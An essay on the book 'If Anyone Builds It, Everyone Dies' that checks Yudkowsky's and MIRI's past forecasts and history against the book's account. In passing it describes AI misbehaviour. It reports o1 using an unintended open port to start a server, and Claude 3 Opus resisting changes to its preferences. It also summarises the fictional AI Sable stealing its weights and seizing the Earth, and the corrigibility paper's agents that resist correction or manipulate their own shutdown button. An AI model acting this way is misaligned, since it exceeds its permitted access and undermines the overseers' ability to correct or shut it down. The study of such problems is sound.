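# How "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" presents its authors' own past predictions

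## The book, its authors and their institute

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book for general readers about the danger of superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. The book's thesis, on page 7, is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky and Soares add that they are not exaggerating for effect.

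Little, Brown and Company published the book in the United States on 16 September 2025, with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and it immediately became a New York Times bestseller. Bodley Head publishes it outside the United States. A year later, Linß (2026) reviewed an edition from the German publisher Droemer in *Maschine gegen Mensch*. In an anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026.

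Each chapter of the book ends with a QR code that leads to an online supplement, which MIRI's communications team assembled. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to stand on its own and cover the whole core argument, and put answers to common questions and longer background discussions on the website. A point missing from the printed book may therefore still appear online, where people who read only the print will not see it.

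### The basic concepts

Present AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training rather than rules written by hand. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how engineers train them. They start with billions of random numbers, called "weights", which determine how the system turns an input into an output. After each output, an automatic process nudges every weight according to whether it made the correct answer more or less probable, and this is repeated billions of times. Training large networks this way is called "deep learning". A hand-written spam filter might contain a line that blocks any message mentioning a lottery, which a programmer can find and change, but a trained filter has only weights and no such line.

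Alignment is the task of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The everyday version is a call centre that pays its staff for keeping calls short and finds that they have started hanging up on customers. The managers rewarded something close to what they wanted, and got the thing they rewarded. (MIRI worked on this problem for more than a decade before anyone called it "alignment". In older documents the usual phrase is "Friendly AI".)

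An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which one AI designs a smarter one, which designs a smarter one still. People in the older debates called it "FOOM". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the loop would eventually run into physical limits, but they compare it to a supernova, which vaporises nearby planets even though its heat is finite.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A "fast" takeoff lasts days to months, while a "slow" or "continuous" one means years of visible steps. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses the common alternative names, "hard" and "soft". The board game Go gives some idea of a fast passage in a narrow field. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that MIRI wrote separately from the book, says Go programs took about a year to go from never beating even the weakest human professionals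 to never losing to the strongest.

Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. Timelines are separate from takeoff, which is how quickly AI improves after reaching human level, so a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other. For example, one person may expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, while another may expect human-level AI in 2030 followed by ten years of gradual improvement.

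### The argument in outline

In the book's introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares sort predictions into "hard calls", about when something will happen or by what path, and "easy calls", about where things will end up. For example, someone playing against Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, can be sure of losing without being able to foresee any of its moves. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), they deny being clever enough to predict things that are hard to predict, but say that the fate of humanity after superintelligence can be an easy call (p. 9 of the book). They treat the date of superintelligence's arrival as a hard call.

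Six chapters then make the case for the easy call. The authors break intelligence into two skills, predicting the world and steering it toward a chosen outcome, and note that the known laws of physics allow machines to surpass brains at both. They describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the training procedure, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and work out what behaviour they encode, as Kraus (2025) puts it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The authors compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

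Yudkowsky and Soares say that a machine "wants" something when it behaves as if it did, as the chess program Stockfish wants to win. They make no claim here about feelings, but they think that training a system to succeed also trains it to want in this sense. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which the company set to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. One server was not running because the programmers had made a mistake. o1 found an open port, started the server through it and completed the task, though nobody had trained it or asked it to use this method.

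The authors use evolution to predict what such a system would want. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left humans with a taste for sweetness. Humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. By the same reasoning, an AI trained to be helpful may acquire drives that match helpfulness during training but not afterwards. The authors call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (p. 74). Kraus objects that AI companies can pause training, run tests and make changes, whereas no engineer could do this with evolution. The book's argument depends on the analogy with evolution more than on any other step, and it is also the step that lay readers are least able to check.

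The authors argue that a superintelligence with strange goals could harm people without hating them. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their habitat because they want the land. They think humanity would fare in a conflict with a superintelligence like a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army.

The second part of the book is a three-chapter story about an AI named Sable, which steals a copy of its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the Earth. The authors offer it as one possible route among many. In the third part they argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, since a method can pass every test on weaker systems and still fail on the first system able to kill everyone. They compare the problem to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, and conclude that nobody should be allowed to try.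 They propose an international treaty under which inspectors monitor all the computing power that could train more powerful AI. They suggest a threshold so low that owning nine of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring would be illegal, and they would have the treaty powers destroy a rogue datacenter if necessary.

Sympathetic readers do not all go the whole way. Mowshowitz agrees with the thesis after inserting the word "probably" before "dies".

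### The authors and MIRI

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, attended neither high school nor college, so his standing rests almost entirely on more than twenty years of writing and how well it has held up. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he began by trying to build artificial general intelligence (a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind), soon saw that it might be very hard to control, and turned to making AI safe. He also founded LessWrong, the website where much of the early argument about AI risk took place.

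Soares worked at Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI in 2014. He became its executive director the next year and its president in 2023. He has written on decision theory and on how a machine might learn what people value. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* credits him with about half the work of turning Yudkowsky's polarising and very wordy style into a readable popular book. Any forecast from before 2014 is Yudkowsky's or the institute's, though Soares shares responsibility for what the book says about it.

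The history of the institute, by its own account, runs as follows:

- 2000: Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed AI up.
- By about 2003: Yudkowsky concludes that aligning a smarter-than-human AI would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turns to that problem.
- 2006–2012: The institute concentrates on building a community, through Yudkowsky's blog posts and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.
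- 2013: It becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explains that Singularity University had acquired the Summit and that the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion.
- 2013–2018: It works on "agent foundations", mathematical research into how an ideal reasoning and goal-pursuing system would work, meant as groundwork for alignment.
- 2017–2020: It tries a second line of alignment research with much more engineering in it.
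- 2020–2022: Its leaders lose confidence that any of this research will bear fruit in time.
- From 2023: It turns to warning the public and policymakers.

The middle dates overlap because MIRI has dated the change in its work differently in two documents. On its history page, it dates the mathematical phase to 2013–2018, but in a strategy update it describes engineering-heavy work as its main focus from 2017 (MIRI 2024).

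The change of mood became public on 1 April 2022, when Yudkowsky announced in a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the institute had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development. Broad public communication and policy change were now its top priority, though it continued some technical research. The book is part of that campaign. Its authors are trying to get a treaty signed, and they have chosen their material to serve that aim, including what they say about their own past.

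### Why the authors' past matters

A reader who has never trained a neural network can judge whether the story about sucralose is coherent, but most readers will rely to some degree on the authors' word that it is a good guide to what happens inside a machine.

The book's promoters emphasize its authors' long experience. Little, Brown says Yudkowsky and Soares have studied the thinking of smarter-than-human machines "for decades", though Soares's biography on the same page gives "over a decade". In an endorsement, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price notes that the two were writing about these risks before the AI industry existed in its present form. The blogger behind *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expected a clear explanation because Yudkowsky had spent over twenty years in the field, but was disappointed. Opponents also treat Yudkowsky as the person to answer. In *Unfalsifiable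 Stories of Doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call him the central figure of the AI safety community and the book the closest thing that community has to a canonical case.

If the authors' long experience counts in their favour, what they said during those years has to count too, whether for or against them. Mowshowitz mentions a success that the authors bring up themselves. Yudkowsky once said that a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding (working out the shape a protein takes), which many people called crazy, and DeepMind then solved much more of the problem without a superintelligence. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) brings up a failure, Yudkowsky's old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". How much a reader trusts the book will depend partly on which of these predictions they have heard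 about.

Either story is limited evidence. The Guardian's reviewer grants that one can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Yudkowsky and Soares have a more specific defence, since they distinguish hard calls from easy ones, and a missed date is a failure at the hard kind, which they now decline to make. This defence is fair but incomplete, because somebody has to decide which calls are easy, and a person who was once sure of something false presumably thought it was an easy call. An old forecast is therefore most informative when its author was confident, whatever it was about.

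How the authors recount their past predictions is also evidence. Writers who report their misses along with their hits let readers adjust for error, whereas omitting the misses makes a record look better than it is. To tell which has happened, a reader needs to see the original statement and its date first, then the book's version, and then the critics' objections and the authors' replies. This order guards against hindsight, because it is very easy to read into a 2001 essay what its author came to believe by 2025.

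The written record is long enough for the comparison on five subjects: the dates the authors gave, the speed of takeoff, the prospects of neural networks, MIRI's mathematical research, and the difficulty of alignment. On each, the authors may claim something outright, imply it, or leave it out. An omission from the printed book matters less if the online supplement includes the missing material.

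## The history of MIRI as the book tells it

The book's introduction opens with a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of AI scientists signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky and Soares also signed it, but thought it a severe understatement. They then explain who they are, which leads into the history of MIRI.

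Yudkowsky and Soares begin on page 5 by calling MIRI "the first organized group" to say that someone would predictably develop superintelligent AI, that it might be technically difficult to make it help humanity, and that work on this should start right away instead of waiting for an emergency. They say the institute began studying machine superintelligence in 2001.

On page 6, the authors write that MIRI had "some downstream effects that we now regard with ambivalence or regret". One example is that, at a conference MIRI organised, its people introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of what became Google DeepMind, to their first major funder. Another is that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and with a "critical" part in the decision to start OpenAI. The authors also write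 that, years before any of the current AI companies existed, people who wanted to build genuinely smart AI knew MIRI's warnings as the ones they had to dismiss.

The introduction then covers the field's milestones, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to the reasoning models of 2024. Safety research fell far behind, and the authors conclude that humanity cannot engineer its way to safety in time.

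### The founding aim

According to its history page, MIRI was founded to speed up AI, which is close to the opposite of its present campaign. The book's introduction covers this history, according to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides that worked from the hardcover. SuperSummary reports that Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to build superintelligence, began to suspect in 2001 that it might not reliably act in humanity's interests, and by 2003 understood how difficult alignment was.

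Soares and Yudkowsky are blunter in the online supplement. In *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, they write that the institute began "as a project to build superintelligence". Yudkowsky took a year to realise that this "wouldn't automatically go well", and a couple more to realise that making it go well would be "rather tricky".

The supplement also clarifies the order of events, which a reader of the print book could get wrong. SuperSummary's profile of Yudkowsky says he first tried to build a superintelligence himself, then turned to safety and established MIRI. That order is backwards, since he founded the institute to build a superintelligence. The mistake may be SuperSummary's alone, but it is easy to make because the book dates the start of MIRI's work to a year after its founding.

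The book is more candid about MIRI's early focus than MIRI's appeal to donors is. In its end-of-year fundraiser, MIRI (2025) said that its main focus "from 2000 to ~2022" was technical research on how to build such AI without catastrophe. This contradicts MIRI's own history page, at least for the first year.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) supports the book's dates. In it, Yudkowsky asked whether an artificial mind would take actions that were "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", so the institute was working on the question by 2001. He also undertook to describe the design features and cognitive architecture required to produce a benevolent AI, which suggests he thought he was well on the way to solving the problem. This fits the supplement's account, in which he first saw that there was a problem and only later saw that it was hard.

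### Regret and admitted error

A doctor may regret that a patient reacted badly to a drug that was the right one to prescribe, or may admit to having diagnosed the wrong disease. The doctor is unhappy about the outcome in both cases, but only the misdiagnosis is much reason to doubt the doctor's next diagnosis.

The passage on page 6 expresses regret of the first kind. In the part that Mowshowitz quotes in his review, the authors say that they are unhappy with how things turned out, but not that they had expected the introduction to a funder, or their warnings in general, to have some other effect. They probably did make a forecast that failed, because people who spend years telling engineers that a technology could kill everyone presumably expect some of them to slow down. But the authors do not state that forecast there or mark it as wrong.

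The book's account of 2000 to 2003 does include an admitted error. Yudkowsky believed that superintelligence would go well more or less by itself, and he now thinks he was wrong. The error matters because it concerns what happens to everyone once superintelligence exists, a question the book treats as an easy call.

In Yudkowsky's defence, he was about 21, dropped the belief within a year or so, and has held roughly the opposite view for more than two decades. Still, he changed his mind by thinking harder about the same question, with no superintelligence, or anything close to one, to observe. That is to his credit, but it is also some evidence that the question is easier to get wrong than the phrase "easy call" suggests.

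Yudkowsky has been harsher about this elsewhere. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 essay, he wrote that he had believed the Singularity (the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence) to be invulnerable. He also wrote that people who want to build AGI rarely admit ignorance because anyone who says "I'm not ready to write code" loses a great deal of status. His homepage once called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and told visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That disclaimer covers *Creating Friendly AI*, so it is a little awkward to count 2001 towards his seniority.

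The supplement brings up the early error when it addresses whether Soares and Yudkowsky have conflicts of interest. The question is fair, since both draw their salaries from MIRI, which depends on donations from people who think the danger is real. Part of their answer is that they can change their minds because they have done so before: "We've pivoted once, and we'd love to pivot again."

This is worth something, but not a lot. The change of mind is over twenty years old, and only one of the two authors made it, since Soares did not join MIRI until 2014. It was also a change towards greater alarm. MIRI's leaders later lost hope in their research and then turned to public warnings, and these were also changes towards greater alarm. So the history gives no example of these authors accepting good news about AI risk. They would no doubt reply that there has been very little.

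On the same page they ask readers to judge the arguments, not the characters or motives of the people making them, because a biased person who says it is raining may still be right. This is good advice, but readers who followed it would not need most of the history in the introduction.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

The basic facts of the two episodes are undisputed. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, dates the DeepMind introduction to 2010 and names venture capitalist Peter Thiel as the funder. It also reports that Altman suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

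Transformer's *Book Review* includes a more damaging remark by Altman, that Yudkowsky has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The passage on page 6, as Mowshowitz quotes it, contains only the milder remarks about getting people interested in AGI and the decision to start OpenAI. Although Altman is hardly a neutral witness and the authors had no duty to print the harsher remark, it shows their problem most plainly, because by his account the man who wants AI development stopped did the most to speed it up.

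Mowshowitz finds "ambivalence or regret" too mild. He takes the passage as an admission that the authors' earlier efforts to prevent disaster have often not gone well by their own standards. Since the effects included funding DeepMind and inspiring OpenAI, he would even say the efforts "backfired spectacularly". He suggests that when ambitious people hear that a technology is powerful enough to end the world, some conclude that it must be exciting and important, which gives each of them a reason to build it before somebody else monopolises it or uses it for something bad. He also repeats Benjamin Hoffman's nickname for the book, "Torment Nexus II", which refers to a running joke about a technology company that proudly builds the horror a novelist had warned against.

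Transformer's reviewer retells the same events as a Greek tragedy, with Yudkowsky as the hero who brings about what he tries to prevent. The review supplies a larger cast than page 6 does:

- Greg Brockman, later a co-founder of OpenAI, was an avid reader of Yudkowsky when young.
- Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, was an early follower of the effective altruist and rationalist movement that Yudkowsky helped to start.
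- Shane Legg was already a longtime devotee when Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel.

The reviewer ends by worrying that the book will fix Yudkowsky in the role of Cassandra, whose warnings everyone ignored until it was too late. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of the review, because several of the people who went on to found AI companies read Yudkowsky closely and believed about half of what he told them.

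The same facts cast doubt on the authors' sentence about warnings that AI builders had to dismiss. If Legg, Brockman and Altman are at all typical, MIRI was the reason some builders took superintelligence seriously in the first place. They accepted that it was possible and enormously important but rejected or set aside the conclusion that building it would be a disaster, and a warning can fail in that way without anyone dismissing it.

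Nobody can say how much of the AI race MIRI caused. Without MIRI's help in 2010, Hassabis and Legg might have found another backer within the year, or DeepMind might have failed for lack of money.

The uncertainty affects how a reader should take the confession. People usually trust a narrator more after an admission against interest, and this is one, because the authors could have kept quiet about a story that embarrasses their cause. But by regretting that they helped DeepMind and OpenAI into existence, they also claim a hand in founding two of the most important companies in the field. The admission makes them look influential as well as candid, so it hurts their reputation less than an equally frank paragraph about a failed forecast would have.

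### Was MIRI first?

MIRI and the book's publishers make stronger and weaker versions of the priority claim. On its history page, MIRI says it was "among the first" to recognise how important superintelligence would be, and the first organisation to advocate for alignment and work on it as a technical problem. Bodley Head, the book's British publisher, calls Yudkowsky "the founder of the field of AI alignment research". In its blurb, the American publisher calls Yudkowsky and Soares "two of the field's earliest researchers". That is a stretch for Soares, who arrived at MIRI fourteen years after its founding. The description fits him only if the field began around the time it got its present name.

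The worry is much older than MIRI. Burden et al. (2023), in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, treat the alignment problem as a refinement of concerns found in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. They also discuss Alan Turing, who conceded in his paper on machine intelligence that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote about the dangers or the prospects of superhuman machines in the 1960s. Burden et al. describe most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative, so MIRI may still have been the first to treat it as a practical task.

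The authors' own wording on page 5 is narrower than the publishers'. It refers to an "organized group", which excludes all of these predecessors because they wrote as individuals, so the claim is probably true. But it needs a later starting date than the institute's founding, because in 2000 the organisation existed to build superintelligence. It could not have told anyone that superintelligence might be hard to shape before 2001, and Yudkowsky did not grasp how hard until about 2003.

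Being early gives the authors some credibility, because it is hard to accuse Yudkowsky of following a fashion or promoting an industry in 2001, when there was no AI boom to exploit and very little status or money in worrying about superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence that his answer is correct. Many people have been the first to ask a good question and then got the answer wrong, as Yudkowsky himself did between 2000 and 2003.

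### The paper and the word "alignment"

The supplement makes a more specific claim of priority, and this one does not hold up. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* says that the authors' 2014 paper, which named the problem of "corrigibility", also introduced the term "AI alignment problem" in place of MIRI's older "Friendly AI" and other people's "control problem".

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), in the version published for a conference workshop in January 2015, never uses the phrase "alignment problem". It uses the word "aligned" twice, both times in passing, about whether a system's interests or motivations match its programmers'. An earlier draft could have contained the phrase, but the timing makes this unlikely. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the paper on 18 October 2014, described corrigibility as a new problem area in "Friendly AI research".

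MIRI changed its vocabulary a few weeks later. In the LessWrong thread *when was the term ai alignment coined*, a commenter from MIRI reports that drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Another contributor identifies that agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, as the first MIRI paper to use the term.

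It is unclear whether MIRI coined the term "alignment". The MIRI commenter recalls that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook, suggested it to the institute in 2014. Russell was certainly using similar words that year, since a LessWrong post about his textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, refers to a 2014 item on what he called the "AI value alignment problem". But when someone in the thread asked Russell in person, he said he had not coined the name. Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in a little-noticed 2002 paper. Even "corrigibility" came from outside MIRI, proposed by Robert Miles in a May 2014 discussion on Yudkowsky's Facebook page.

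Yudkowsky and Soares have the right year, and MIRI did a great deal to spread the term, which OpenAI and DeepMind later adopted. But both men also wrote the paper, and they have misremembered its contents in a way that favours them. That is a reason, though not a scandal, to check their other recollections against any documents that exist.

The paper is better evidence for a substantive claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make on the same supplement page. In 2024, experimenters found that Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic, resisted attempts to modify its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares say that well-informed people had expected this since the 2000s, and that MIRI had been giving the reasoning for well over a decade.

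In the paper, Soares and colleagues consider an AI that acts to get the highest expected score on some measure, U. If its programmers try to replace U with another measure, the AI will rate the change badly, because it judges everything by U and a future self with a different goal will score worse on U. It therefore has an incentive to resist correction or deceive its programmers, even if it fully understands that they meant to give it the other goal. In a footnote, they add that such a system might pursue the intended goal only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction.

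They then tried to design a solution and failed. Their test case was an AI with a shutdown button, which scores points for its normal task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. If shutting down earns too few points, the AI has a reason to stop people pressing the button. If it earns too many, the AI has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its programmers. Adjusting the scores so that the AI is indifferent to whether the button is pressed creates another problem. Suppose the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. An AI with this adjustment would build a small arm to press its own button whenever the coin came up tails, because under the adjusted scoring that raises its expected score to 10.

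The prediction that an AI would protect its goals was therefore in print, with reasons, about ten years before the experiment. Two things limit how much credit the authors can take for it. First, they acknowledge that they did not originate the idea. The 2015 paper cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work alongside Yudkowsky's, and in the supplement they allow that some science fiction writer may have had the idea in the 1940s. Second, the paper deals with an idealised agent that has an explicit scoring rule, whereas Claude is a neural network trained largely on human writing. Claude's behaviour matched the prediction but could have had other causes, such as learning from people, who also tend to resist having their values changed.

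## The dates the authors once gave and the book's refusal to give one

In 2015, Soares and colleagues explained why an AI would protect its goals but did not say when anyone would see it happen. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares make a principle of not giving dates. They write on page 8 that "competent futurism is built around knowing the difference" between easy calls and hard ones. They think it is fairly easy to notice that the laws of physics allow some machine and to predict that somebody will eventually build it. Getting the year right has historically been much harder.

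### Ice cubes and lottery tickets

Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the book's two everyday examples. The authors do not know how a lottery player will choose numbers or which numbers will come up, but they can say with great confidence that the ticket will lose. No one can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be after ten minutes in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt. Both predictions can be made without knowing the details, because almost every way the details could go leads to the same result.

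Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome of building superintelligence is like this, though they say on page 9 that they do not know when the world would end, or "even whether we have ten years left". In the online supplement, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they give the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

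The forecast is also conditional. Soares said on PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd* that the publisher wanted "will kill us all" in the subtitle, and that the authors fought for "would" for the same reason the title starts with "if".

Sorting predictions into hard and easy calls this way protects a forecaster who has missed dates. Suppose someone predicts that a dangerous machine will exist by 2010 and that its owners will then destroy the world. If 2010 passes without the machine, the date was a hard call, which nobody could reliably have got right, and the claim about destruction stands because nobody has built the machine. Missed dates can never count against an easy call of this kind, and once superintelligence is built and the call about it can be tested, there may be nobody left to judge the result. Barnett and colleagues put the word "unfalsifiable" in the title of their reply to the book.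 The word is about right for the forecast alone, although evidence about how present AI systems behave could still weaken the argument behind it.

The separation is legitimate, though. An engineer who says that a corroded bridge will fall by spring can be wrong about the date and still be right about the corrosion. The important question is how the engineer became so sure of the date.

### Nanotechnology by 2010

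Yudkowsky's best-known missed date concerns molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom, which Eric Drexler popularized in *Engines of Creation*. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, when he was about 20. Yudkowsky noted that laboratory instruments could already place single atoms, that one extrapolation reached the atomic scale around 2035, and that Drexler was by then estimating roughly 2013. He added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010."

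That date is for the arrival of the technology. Yudkowsky made a separate claim about what would follow, "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of something powerful enough to destroy the planet, and he thought the way out was to build superintelligence first. The Guardian's reviewer merges the two forecasts by writing that Yudkowsky claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who put no year on extinction in that passage. The date was wrong, but the claim about misuse is untested because nobody has built the technology.

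The longer version does not excuse him. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave nanotechnology a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint. These figures assumed that progress continued at its current rate. He then moved the midpoint to "2010, or earlier", citing a series of reported breakthroughs and large investments. The technology had not arrived by 2020. Anyone can be wrong about a date, but someone who regards dates as impossibly hard calls should not be 95% sure of an eighteen-year window.

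The forecast also explains why MIRI began in such a hurry. In his plan proposing the institute, Yudkowsky called AI the best candidate for reaching the Singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He therefore wanted a self-improving AI before nanotechnology arrived, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. His projection of the future without intervention ended "with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested designing survival stations in space ahead of time, so that some of humanity would outlast the war.

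He thought most of the Earth's population would probably be casualties and saw "a significant probability" that humanity would die out, a much milder prediction than the one he now makes about superintelligence.

### The Singularity moves from 2025 to 2008

Yudkowsky also gave several dates for the Singularity itself, and for about five years they got earlier. On 18 November 1996, when he was 17, he announced an essay whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*). Ten days later he told a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in a magazine interview that human history would be over in less than thirty years, and that he expected the Singularity in "approximately 2025" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*).

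That date can be reconstructed from his assumptions. He took the human brain to perform 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day 10^12, and he assumed that computing power doubles every eighteen months. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years, which leads to late 2021. Computers would then do the research, so each doubling would take half as long as the one before: eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half, and so on. Those intervals add up to three years, which gives a date of about 2025.

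Yudkowsky did not entirely believe this, and called the arguments "totally implausible" in the same email. Decades later he wrote an imaginary conversation in which he teases the roboticist Hans Moravec for getting a date of around 2010 from the same sort of comparison. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes a version of the essay in which Yudkowsky has the numbers match in 2021 and adds that he would like to do it sooner.

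By January 2001, when he was 21, Yudkowsky had moved his estimate for the Singularity down to 2008. A correspondent on a mailing list remembered earlier dates of 2035 and 2025 and asked what had changed. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) warned him not to count on the Singularity to free him from his mortgage, since the range still ran to 2020. But 2025 now seemed "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that the correspondent could safely rely on it happening by then.

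Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the change:

- He had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, where he had once imagined the whole human race pooling its machines.
- He had concluded that the brain needs its enormous parallel power mainly because neurons are slow, firing about 200 times a second. This cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude.
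- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
- He had stopped asking how absurd it was to think he would ever collect Social Security, and started asking when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity.

The first two are claims to private technical insight, and they caused most of the error. The old date came from a crude calculation about hardware that Yudkowsky distrusted, and the new one came from his belief that he understood minds well enough to build one cheaply. A year later, *Re: When Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". He later explained that he had started from his real guess, the narrower range, and moved the ends outward until a Singularity outside them no longer seemed very likely. The wider range was his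 attempt at caution, but it was also wrong, and the date he gave at 17 was the least inaccurate of these predictions.

Some of the early dates were goals, and critics should not count them as predictions. Yudkowsky described his 1999 plan as a way of changing the future, and called 2010 a deadline and "not the most likely date". In 2001 he insisted that he did not "project" the Singularity but had a target date of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of hitting if given a hundred million dollars a year. His emails of 2001 and 2002 are harder to excuse this way, because in them he was answering people who had asked what he expected.

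### What he disowned

Yudkowsky was already retracting claims in September 1998, around his nineteenth birthday, when he wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had got "large chunks" of the 1996 essay wrong. He later added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* saying that much of it had become obsolete since the institute's founding in July 2000. His reason was that he now thought a small private team might build a self-improving AI with fewer resources than the plan assumed, which made him more optimistic about his schedule.

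Yudkowsky later added general disclaimers. The one on his old homepage covered everything up to 2001. On his current site, he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes all of the predictions above.

A blanket disclaimer is honest as far as it goes, but readers can't learn from it which claims failed or why. It also doesn't cover some relevant later material. Garfinkel cites a recruiting page, written by 2005, in which Yudkowsky still expected one of his theories to let a very small team of brilliant people build an AI at the institute. He gave no date there, but three years after the disclaimer's cut-off he still had the confidence in his own insight that had led to his 2008 date.

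### Garfinkel's post and the replies

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote most of his post after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" announcement of April 2022. He worried that people new to the subject were becoming more frightened than the arguments warranted because they deferred to Yudkowsky. He put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

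Garfinkel gave six examples. He considered two of them clear misses: the nanotechnology forecast and the belief that a small team could build transhuman AI by about 2010. For the second, he also cited the institute's description of Flare, a programming language it was designing to build such an AI, which it said would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". He thought three more examples showed overconfidence, though the questions were still open: Yudkowsky's position on the speed of takeoff, his early case for AI risk, and his use of mathematical arguments that a capable AI must act as if it had one consistent goal. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had too many gaps to support that.

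The sixth example was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the other five into account. Garfinkel knew about the essays on his early mistakes, but read them as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to become alarmed about misaligned AI. The error that the book admits to is of the same kind, since the book presents the young Yudkowsky of 2000 as not yet worried enough. He was in fact extremely worried about a different technology, and was rushing to build AI because of it.

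Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in a subheading and wrote that a full survey "would surely give a more positive impression". He acknowledged that he had not read some of the documents properly, and he gave about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. After the discussion, he said he might drop the example about mathematical arguments.

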